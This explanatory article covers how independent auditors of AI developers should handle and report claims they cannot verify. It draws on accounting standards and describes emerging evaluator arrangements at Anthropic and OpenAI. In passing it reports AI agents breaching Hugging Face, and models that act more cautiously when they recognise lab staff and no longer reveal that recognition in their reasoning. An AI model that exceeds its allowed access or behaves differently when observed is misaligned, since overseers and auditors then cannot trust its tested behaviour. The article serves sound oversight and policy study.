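# How independent auditors report what they cannot verify about AI developers

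## What an audit report says, and which AI practices resist checking

In an audit, an independent examiner checks a claim so that other people can decide whether to rely on it. Accountants do this for company finances. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) was an early call to make AI developers' claims checkable too. It argued that people affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise these claims, and that when nobody can verify them, developers may race each other and neglect safety, security and privacy. Some developers now give outsiders access. But auditors still have to write a report when, as often happens, they cannot check how much computing power trained a model, what data went into it, or how staff use models that the public never sees.

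### The parts of an audit

An audit opinion is an auditor's stated conclusion on whether a claim or report is right when judged by agreed criteria. Suppose a shopkeeper selling her business gives the buyer a list that values her stock at £200,000, and the buyer hires an accountant to check it. The list is the claim. The criteria might be to count every item and value it at what the shop paid. Without agreed criteria, two honest people can reach different totals. The accountant gathers evidence by counting the stock and reading invoices, then gives a conclusion in a written report, which the buyer relies on.

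The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for audits of anything other than past financial accounts, so it is the natural standard to use for AI. It requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Having more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. As a rule, evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside, and what the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what someone tells her. This makes auditing AI difficult because the most useful evidence usually comes from inside the developer.

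Auditors also ask for written representations, which are signed statements by the audited company that something is true. AI evaluators often call these attestations. The standard requires auditors to request them, but they are never enough on their own. One of them concerns completeness, meaning whether the company showed the auditor everything it should have. An accountant who counts a shopkeeper's stockroom correctly will still get the total wrong if the shopkeeper has a second stockroom and doesn't mention it.

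### Four opinions and two depths of work

Auditors are concerned with material errors, meaning those large or important enough to change a reader's decision. A missing vanload of televisions would probably be material to the buyer, unlike a lost box of pencils. A problem is pervasive when it affects more than one part of what the auditor is examining, or is so central that a reader cannot understand the whole without knowing about it. Accountants call it a scope limitation when the auditor cannot get enough suitable evidence about something within the audit. A locked door is not a scope limitation if the accountant can get the same evidence another way, such as from a supplier's delivery records.

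Accountants have four kinds of opinion to choose from:

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | The shop's stock list |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The claim is right, with no reservation | The list is right |
| Qualified | The claim is right except for one identified matter | The list is right except for the cold store, which the accountant could not enter |
| Adverse | The claim is materially and pervasively wrong | Goods on the list are missing from nearly every room |
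| Disclaimer | The auditor could not obtain enough evidence to conclude at all | The shopkeeper opened one room in ten, so the accountant gives no opinion |

There are also two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires deeper work and supports a positive conclusion that, in the accountant's opinion, the list is right. Limited assurance supports only a statement that nothing wrong came to the accountant's attention. The IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2018) classes the review of a company's accounts as limited assurance. Such a review consists mainly of asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible together. In the shop, that might mean interviewing the owner and comparing the total with last year's.

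The parties agree on the depth of an audit before work starts, but the opinion depends on what the auditor finds. So a limited-assurance report can carry no reservation, and a reasonable-assurance engagement can end in a disclaimer.

### Audits, evaluations and company reports

Most outside scrutiny of AI so far has taken the form of model evaluation. Researchers typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, from verification, which determines whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. A frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, does both, with deep access to the company's unpublished information.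 The paper uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

An evaluation can therefore be evidence in an audit, but it is rarely enough to reach a conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. An auditor also can't learn from a model's answers which employees were using it last March.

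Developers often publish their own report, called a "system card", with a new model. It summarises test results, sometimes with little detail on the methods. Its writers know far more than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

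Readers can verify few of AI developers' claims from published documents alone, according to *From Claim to Check*, a study by Chaudhury from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and scored each on a six-field rubric for whether a reader could reproduce it. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the evaluation ran.

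This is a small sample on a custom rubric, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. More importantly, it tested only public information. An auditor with access might be able to check the other 79% by asking for the missing procedure or rerunning the test. But even with access, an auditor could not tell whether an ambiguously worded claim is true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study at the same conference, also found that most claims were not well supported. It analysed 412 claims from 68 model cards (short descriptions that developers post alongside a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project, and rated 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%. The two studies used different scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% doesn't mean much.

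### Three practices that are hard to check

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is commonly used to decide which models deserve special scrutiny, although Brundage and colleagues prefer to go by capability. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each one actually performed per second, times the seconds they ran. But those inputs come from the company's own logs, and the run has often ended before the auditor arrives. Even with a perfect log from one data centre, the auditor can't tell whether a second one contributed. Developers are also reluctant to disclose the number. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive.

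The claims about training data that are difficult to verify tend to be negative, such as a developer's claim that it left out a certain collection of books, or that benchmark questions did not leak into the training set and inflate the score. An auditor can show that a book is in the data by finding one copy, but to show that it is absent, she needs every version of the data, some confidence that there is no more of it elsewhere, and a way to recognise the book in paraphrase or translation. Disclosure rules do not remove this problem. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a gap between the disclosures that rules require and the enforcement that would make companies comply.

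Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. If a company keeps its most dangerous systems in-house, tests of its public products reveal little about them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) recounts one such case, in which Anthropic chose in early 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its potential for misuse. Claims about internal use also concern conduct over months, such as which teams ran the model, with what permissions, and who monitored it. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the standard, assurance about a period is usually harder to obtain than assurance about a single point in time.

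### Why a claim resists checking

An auditor can fail to confirm any of these claims for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what anyone can do about it.

Sometimes the evidence exists and the company refuses access. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, observe that companies usually cite trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these reasons are good, but the auditor still lacks the evidence. Even generous access has limits. Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now work at Anthropic with access close to that of its own risk teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they still cannot see a few categories of information, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could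 leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it.

A company can also restrict access by limiting how long evaluators have with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, NPR reported. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

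In other cases, an auditor with full access to the company still could not verify a claim, because no method exists for doing so. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural testing cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. Research at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gives one reason to take this argument seriously. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that when the researchers varied the identity of the person talking to a model but kept the tasks the same, the models behaved differently and tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder for an auditor to spot.

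Researchers are working on technical ways around the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* covered several, including confidential computing (hardware that keeps data sealed while a program runs on it), zero-knowledge proofs (which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data) and recomputation (rerunning part of a calculation to see whether the result matches). An auditor who needs an answer soon cannot assume that any of these methods is ready for the claim she is checking.

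Finally, the developer may not have kept the evidence. It might have deleted old versions of a dataset, or never logged which jobs ran on a cluster. Neither more access nor better science helps then, unless some other trace survives. Having someone present earlier does help, but only with future models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company and can observe models during training.

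Accounting standards handle some of these situations better than others. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text lists destroyed records, events before the auditor arrived, and limits imposed by the company among the causes of a scope limitation. A claim that nobody knows how to test has no obvious place on that list. It should come up before the auditor accepts the engagement, since she is supposed to accept only if she expects to be able to get the evidence. The causes are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that says it no longer has some logs may have lost them or may be refusing to share them.

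### Who audits AI developers in late 2026

Very few organisations do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, contracts were confidential, and assessments were one-off. The closest example they found was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. They counted it among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit provides.

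In late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had already brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. METR's six people followed in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain narrow categories of information. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs approval before it publishes.

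OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November: METR again, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that Apollo, for example, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

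That makes six outside organisations between the two companies. Government institutes in the UK and the US also test some models before release. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded in January, works on standards and does not conduct audits itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) put AVERI's planned staff at 14. Growth will be difficult because people with the right skills are often the ones AI companies want to hire. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

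Independence is a problem too. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. METR discloses that free use of companies' products gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them, although it says it takes no other payment from them. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings, which would include what they cannot verify.

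## Agreeing the claims and finding out why one cannot be verified

Suppose a developer announces that it ran all its dangerous-capability tests on the final version of a new model before releasing it. These tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks an auditor to confirm the announcement. The auditor first has to decide whether to take the job.

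### What an auditor settles before accepting

Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote, an auditor can accept an audit only if she expects to be independent, her team is competent, and both sides understand the terms the same way. She must also expect to get the evidence she needs. The criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. "Reliable" here means that different auditors using the criteria would reach reasonably consistent results. The audit also needs a "rational purpose", so she should ask who will use the report and whether the company is leaving anything out.

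The developer's announcement lacks clear criteria. "All its dangerous-capability tests" could mean the tests in its published safety policy or the ones its staff happened to run that month. "The final version" might or might not include a patch from the day before release. The parties could agree to use the list in the policy and the exact model file that customers received. If they put this off, the developer can later choose whichever meaning fits the auditor's findings.

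The standard also suggests asking the company to acknowledge that it must provide all relevant information, anything else the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff. If a developer refuses, the auditor learns about the problem before starting work.

If the party hiring an auditor proposes terms so restrictive that she expects to disclaim an opinion, she must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to do it. This rule doesn't cover limits that would only lead her to qualify her opinion, so in those cases she has to judge whether the audit is still worth doing.

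The auditor also can't solve the problem by offering a lighter audit. A subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. Once work has begun, she can't switch to limited assurance because she failed to get enough evidence for reasonable assurance. If the terms do change for a good reason, she still can't disregard evidence she already has.

### How a narrower claim hides a gap

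Suppose the developer has lost its test records for the final version but has complete ones for a version from two weeks earlier. Before signing the contract, it proposes a new wording: "We ran the tests listed in Appendix A on the version of 3 April." The auditor verifies this and gives an unmodified opinion. Her report is accurate, but it does not mention the missing records. Readers who remember the original announcement will probably think she confirmed it.

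The standard does not forbid this. An auditor may examine one part of a larger subject, though she may need to make clear that her report does not cover the whole. The standard also suggests that she consider whether that part meets readers' needs, and whether the company is leaving out more important activities that went less well. Criteria written specially for one audit are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. But the standard leaves most of this to her judgement, whereas it requires a reasonable justification for changing the terms during the audit. So a company can narrow a claim most easily before the audit starts.

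Narrow definitions can have the same effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, did not require the company to report it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had reported every incident the law required without mentioning a breach like this one.

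The only outside investigation of that breach was also narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. At least these limits are public, so readers know that the investigation covered only those seven questions.

Narrowing a claim can also be honest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which claim they designed a test to support. It gives the example of a cyber evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so the evaluators could report what the model did within that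 budget, but not the most it could do. A reader can accept a narrower claim if the report also states the wider one and says that the evidence doesn't support it.

To detect the misleading kind, a reader can compare the company's public claim word by word with the claim in the auditor's report. In the example, "all" has become "listed in Appendix A", and "the final version" has become a date. The reader can also check who chose the questions, whether the report gives a reason for each exclusion, and whether anything in last year's report is missing from this year's. None of this works if the company never made the wider claim in public or the report stays private.

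### Finding the cause

Suppose instead that the auditor keeps the original claim, and the developer does not produce the logs of its tests on the final version. To find out why she can't verify the claim, she can ask whether she could do so if the company agreed to all her requests. If she couldn't because no log would settle the claim, the obstacle is the state of the science. An example is a claim that the developer's tests catch every dangerous capability. If the logs would settle the claim but no longer exist, the cause is circumstances. If they exist and the company won't show them to her, the company has imposed the limit.

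Some cases fall between lost evidence and refused access. ISAE 3000 (Revised) mentions a company's document retention policy as one reason evidence might be missing. A developer that was already deleting its test logs after 30 days for years before anyone planned an audit has been unlucky or careless, but one that cut the period from a year to 30 days just after hiring the auditor looks more like a company refusing access. The auditor therefore needs to know when the company adopted the policy, when it deleted the logs, and whether it also deleted other records of the same age. If the company cites secrecy, she can ask whether it has shown the same material to anyone else.

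The reason a claim cannot be verified affects the rest of the audit. Under the standard, if the company imposed the limit, the auditor may reconsider how likely the company's other claims are to be wrong and whether to continue the audit at all. An accident, such as a fire in a data centre, would not normally raise those doubts.

### Trying other evidence

Before she treats the missing logs as a scope limitation, the auditor has several things to try:

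| Other evidence | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records held by third parties | A cloud provider's bills for the days of the tests | The bills show that computers ran, but not which tests |
| Interviews | Separate conversations with the engineers who ran the tests | Engineers may misremember, or have a reason to protect the company |
| Recalculation | Rerunning the tests on the released model and comparing the scores | The company might have run its own tests only after release |
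| Direct observation | Watching the company test its next model | The tests on this model are already over |

Several weak pieces of evidence can be stronger together if they come from different sources. If the cloud bills, the engineers' separate accounts and the rerun scores all agree, the auditor may have enough evidence, but if they conflict, she has to find out why. Evidence from outside the developer isn't always reliable. For example, a cloud provider that owns part of the developer is unlikely to be neutral.

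Recalculation is harder for AI test results than for financial accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may depend on company secrets or infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the auditor has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. The auditor can instead review only the design of the tests, which takes less time and computing power but can't reveal mistakes in how the company carried them out.

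When a company refuses one kind of access, more of another kind sometimes makes up for it. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks as auditors and varying the size of these networks, the number of queries they could send to a model, and how much access they had to its internal workings. On one task, estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to the model's internal workings.

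Another task was to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, and access to the model's internals was decisive. For an auditor who suspects deception, asking more questions is a poor substitute for that access if the company can tamper with the answers. But the models in both tasks were small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so the results may not carry over to an audit of a frontier model.

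If the auditor can't feasibly do extra work or get other evidence, she can't form a conclusion about the claim, even if she has found nothing suspicious.

### What a signed statement can support

At this point the developer may offer to sign a statement that it ran the tests. The accounting standard ISA 580 covers such written representations, and the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, has adopted it as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018). It applies to audits of company accounts, but it explains in more detail than ISAE 3000 (Revised) what these statements can support.

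An auditor needs written statements from managers because some facts are known only to them. For example, an accountant may need to know whether a company intends to keep an investment or sell it, since that can affect how the company should value it. She can look at what the company did in the past, but may still need managers to state their intention in writing. She also can't conclude that managers gave her everything relevant unless she asks them and they confirm that they did.

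But the people signing the letter are the ones whose claim she is checking, and a developer that would make a false announcement might also sign a false letter. So even a reliable representation doesn't reduce the other evidence an auditor needs. In the example, a signature can support the cloud bills and the engineers' accounts but can't replace them.

The letter still has some value. IAASA notes that managers may think harder about a written statement than a spoken one, and that a refusal or a change of wording may point to a problem. Those who sign must have the right responsibilities and know about the matter. They can say that a statement is true "to the best of our knowledge and belief", and the auditor can reasonably accept this if she is satisfied they are well informed. Managers who joined after the events must still sign for the whole period. That rule would matter at an AI company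 whose head of safety had left between the tests and the audit.

If a representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If she can't, she must reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and then how far she can trust everything else they gave her. If managers refuse to sign a representation, she must also discuss the refusal with them and reassess their integrity.

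ISA 580 requires managers to give the auditor two basic representations. In one, they confirm that they have met their responsibility for preparing the accounts. In the other, they confirm that they gave her all relevant information and recorded every transaction. If they withhold these representations, or she doubts the managers' integrity enough to consider the representations unreliable, she must disclaim an opinion on the accounts, because the possible errors are not confined to any one part of them.

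This rule does not apply when managers honestly disclose an exception, for example by writing that they provided everything except records destroyed in a fire. The auditor then considers how much of the accounts the lost records could affect.

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is less strict. It has no automatic disclaimer, and the auditor decides how a refusal to sign should affect her conclusion. That gives an AI company more room to refuse. A refusal also matters more in AI because auditors rely more heavily on information from the company at the lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

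### Why the report should give the cause

An auditor who still can't verify the claim has to tell readers so. The reason it can't be verified changes what readers should believe, and the example below uses invented numbers to show how much.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that companies withhold the evidence for 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. Auditors will then report gaps for 80 false claims and 180 true ones. For a reader who knows nothing else about a claim, a reported gap raises the chance that it is false from 10% to about 31% (80 of 260).

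Now suppose the gaps come from fires, which destroy the evidence for 20% of claims whether they are true or false. Auditors report gaps for 20 false claims and 180 true ones. So 10% of the claims with gaps are false, the same share as among all claims, and a gap gives the reader no evidence about whether a claim is true. How much a gap should change the reader's estimate depends only on the ratio of the gap rate among false claims to the gap rate among true ones, which was four in the first case and is one here.

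If the auditor writes only that she "could not verify" the claim, readers can't tell whether the cause was a refusal or a fire. If half of all reported gaps came from refusals and half from fires, their best estimate would be about 20%, which is too low for refusals and too high for fires.

A refusal can reveal less than this, because many honest companies guard the same kinds of trade secrets as dishonest ones. If companies withheld the evidence for 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones, a refusal would raise the chance that a claim is false only from 10% to about 13%. So it helps readers to know whether the company refuses this material to everyone.

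ISAE 3000 (Revised) requires an auditor who modifies her conclusion to describe the matter that led to it. But she could write only that "logs were unavailable", without saying why. A company with something to hide may also falsely claim to have lost records, if readers forgive that more easily than a refusal to provide them. The auditor should therefore report how she established the cause, or say that she could not establish it.

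### Whether auditors will push for evidence

Companies usually pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the main proposals for AI would also have developers pay. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out one such proposal. The government would set safety outcomes, and licensed "independent verification organizations" would compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers who opted in would get a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

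In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl argues that auditors in such a market would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He mainly compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government certified these agencies too, but any penalty was years away, while being strict would have lost them business immediately.

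Customers may not correct this, because much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on people who never bought the product. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because she doesn't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with an undemanding auditor. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing.

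Supporters of licensing reply that the current system is worse. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about recent hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators. Under their approach, an auditor that failed to achieve the outcomes set by the government could lose its licence and therefore its business.

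The disagreement is largely about how soon anyone would notice a bad audit. The threat of losing a licence is much stronger if the government would find out within months than if it would take a decade. Narrowed claims make bad audits harder to notice, because an auditor can please a client by accepting a smaller claim without writing anything false. A regulator that checks only whether reports are accurate would miss this.

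AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. That gives insurers a reason to ask for evidence, although the losses from a large enough disaster could exceed what any insurer can pay. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but make them disclose their financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and create a body to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

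California has adopted parts of the licensing model. In September 2026 it passed two laws. One creates voluntary state credentials for verification organisations, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029, though the governor has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must turn down work where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and their reports must state the scope of the audit. An audit can help a developer limit its legal liability, but the laws do not require one, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's demands for evidence can choose not to be audited.

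## Choosing between a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer

An auditor who has tried every other source of evidence and still can't confirm a claim has to decide how much the gap should affect her opinion. For company accounts, the rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705). National regulators update their own editions, most recently IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026). ISAE 3000 (Revised), which is more likely to apply to an AI audit, has the same three modified opinions but gives less detail on how to choose among them.

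### Missing evidence and evidence of error

The choice depends on whether the auditor has found an error or merely lacks evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

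If the possible error is not material, she leaves her opinion unmodified.

When evidence is missing, the auditor has to consider how large any errors could be, though there may be none. Suppose the shopkeeper with the £200,000 stock list won't unlock the cold store. If the list puts £10,000 of goods in there, the accountant knows those goods are overstated by at most £10,000, and she can qualify her opinion. If the list puts £150,000 in there, she has to disclaim. In both cases she may believe that all the goods are there, but she has no evidence for it.

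An auditor can't use a disclaimer as a milder substitute for an adverse opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US-listed companies. Under its *AS 3105*, an auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong can't disclaim, because readers would think she didn't know. Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705, an auditor who disclaims for lack of evidence must still describe any other problem she knows of that would have changed her opinion.

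### What counts as pervasive

ISA 705 gives three tests, and a problem is pervasive if it meets any one of them:

- Its effects spread beyond specific items in the accounts.
- Its effects stay within specific items, but those items are or could be a "substantial proportion" of the accounts.
- It concerns the written explanations that accompany the figures, and readers can't understand the accounts without them.

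The IAASB illustrates these choices with sample reports. In one, a company owns part of a foreign business, and the auditor can't see that business's records or speak to its managers and auditors. She judges the possible error material but not pervasive, so she gives a qualified opinion. In another, the obstacle is almost the same, but the investment makes up over 90% of the company's net assets, so she disclaims an opinion even though only one item is affected. In a third, she took the job after the year had ended and missed the stock counts at the start and end of the year, and a faulty new computer system had filled the records of customers' debts with errors. Stock and customers' debts both affect profit and cash flow, so she again disclaims an opinion.

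The number of gaps therefore doesn't decide the opinion, and no set percentage makes a proportion substantial. Few people would dispute that 90% is substantial, but two careful auditors could disagree about 30%.

ISA 705 also requires the auditor to disclaim when she has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because she can't work out how they might interact and what their combined effect might be. The IAASB expects this to be extremely rare in company accounts.

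### The wording of each opinion

Each opinion has its own formula, so that a reader who knows the formulas can tell them apart at a glance:

| Opinion | Characteristic words in ISA 705 |
|---|---|
| Qualified because of an error | "except for the effects of the matter" |
| Qualified because of missing evidence | "except for the possible effects of the matter" |
| Adverse | "do not present fairly" |
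| Disclaimer | "We do not express an opinion" |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes "possible effects" instead of "effects" when the problem is a gap in the evidence rather than a known error. In a disclaimer, the auditor writes that she was "engaged to audit" the accounts, because she can't claim to have audited them. Both ISA 705 and AS 3105 rule out "subject to" as too weak for a qualification.

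The PCAOB adds that the exception must concern what could be wrong in the accounts. An auditor can't write "except for the limitation on our work", because readers would have to guess which figures to distrust. An AI auditor who never saw a developer's test logs could follow the same rule by writing "except for any tests that the developer may not have run on the final version" instead of "except that we did not see the logs", which is less useful to readers.

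ISA 705, unlike ISAE 3000 (Revised), also requires the auditor to explain why she couldn't get the evidence. Another PCAOB rule would suit AI less well. Under AS 3105, an auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures she carried out, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. But AI auditing is a young field, and other auditors would want to know which methods she tried and why they failed.

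### When the company imposes the limit

Suppose the auditor has already accepted the work when managers refuse to show her something, and she expects the refusal to affect her opinion. ISA 705 then gives her a sequence to follow:

1. She asks the managers to remove the limit.
2. If they refuse, she tells the board, unless all its members also manage the company, and looks for other evidence.
3. If she can't find enough, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, she qualifies her opinion.
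4. If the possible effects are pervasive, she resigns, provided that this is practicable and legal. Otherwise she disclaims.

The auditor must also show the board the wording she expects to use, which gives the company a last chance to produce the evidence. If she resigns, she first tells the board about any errors she has found that would have changed her opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete what she can, disclaim an opinion, explain in her report what limited her work, and then resign.

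In audits of financial statements, the IAASB prefers resignation to a disclaimer. That makes sense where other people will hear about the resignation, and the IAASB notes that an auditor may have a duty to tell regulators or the company's owners. But unless a law or contract required disclosure, an AI developer whose auditor resigned could say nothing and hire another. Readers of a published disclaimer would at least learn that an auditor had tried and failed to reach an opinion. The developer might still advertise that it had "undergone an audit", and the disclaimer's use of "engaged to audit" would only partly protect against that. Even so, an auditor of an AI developer should probably secure the right to publish a disclaimer before she starts, and resign only if she loses that right.

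The American standard, AS 3105, is stricter than ISA 705 when a client limits the audit. It says an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts her work, whereas ISA 705 lets her give a qualified opinion if the possible effects are not pervasive. ISA 705 has the advantage of judging a restriction by how much it could hide, since a locked cold store can conceal the same amount of missing stock whether the owner refused to open it or lost the key. But an owner who refuses access is more likely to have something to hide, which supports the American rule. The choice matters for AI because developers have real secrets to protect, and under AS 3105 an honest developer that withheld one of them would ordinarily get no opinion at all.

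ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's standard for assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of historical financial information, requires the auditor to qualify, disclaim or withdraw "as appropriate", and allows withdrawal only where the law permits it.

American accountants are debating a similar condition. AT-C 205, a standard of their professional body, the AICPA, covers examinations in which a company makes a claim and an accountant gives reasonable assurance on it. In February and March, the AICPA published drafts to revise this and related standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). The accounting firm RSM (2026) proposed replacing "when possible under applicable law or regulation" with "when practicable" in a paragraph on scope limitations. If that paragraph concerns withdrawal,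 as the similar words in ISAE 3000 (Revised) do, the change would let an auditor stay on when withdrawing was legal but impractical.

### No clean opinions on single parts

An auditor who can't give an opinion on the accounts as a whole may still be sure about some of the figures. ISA 705 forbids her from giving those figures an unmodified opinion in the same report, and the rule also applies after an adverse opinion. Accountants call these piecemeal opinions, and the PCAOB bans them because they "tend to overshadow or contradict" the disclaimer or adverse opinion.

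If an auditor disclaims an opinion on the whole but vouches for one part, the company could advertise that part and omit the disclaimer. For example, if an accountant disclaimed an opinion on a shop's stock list but said the shopkeeper had counted the hats correctly, the shopkeeper could put "independently verified" above the hats and leave out the rest. The part the accountant vouched for may also be less certain than it looks, because someone who can't trust the stockroom's records has less reason to trust the page about hats.

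The ban still allows a company to hire the auditor separately to report on a single item. It also allows an auditor to disclaim an opinion on a year's profit while giving a clean opinion on what the company owned at the end of that year. This can happen in a first audit, when the auditor counted the closing stock but arrived too late to count the opening stock. The two opinions don't conflict, because neither covers the accounts as a whole. Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), if a report consists of several aspects, the auditor may give a separate conclusion on each, with different levels of assurance.

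In audits of AI developers, the ban can keep important findings from the people who need them. Someone deciding whether to buy access to a model may want to know that its developer ran the safety tests, even if the auditor could confirm nothing else. If the auditor must give a single overall opinion and issues a disclaimer, the buyer won't find out.

### The US regulator's refusal

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, does not accept accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because the scope of the audit was limited. The SEC staff's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins* explains that the auditor in such cases was unable to carry out all the procedures that professional standards require to support an opinion. The staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) goes further and treats a scope qualification as meaning that the required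 audit has not taken place.

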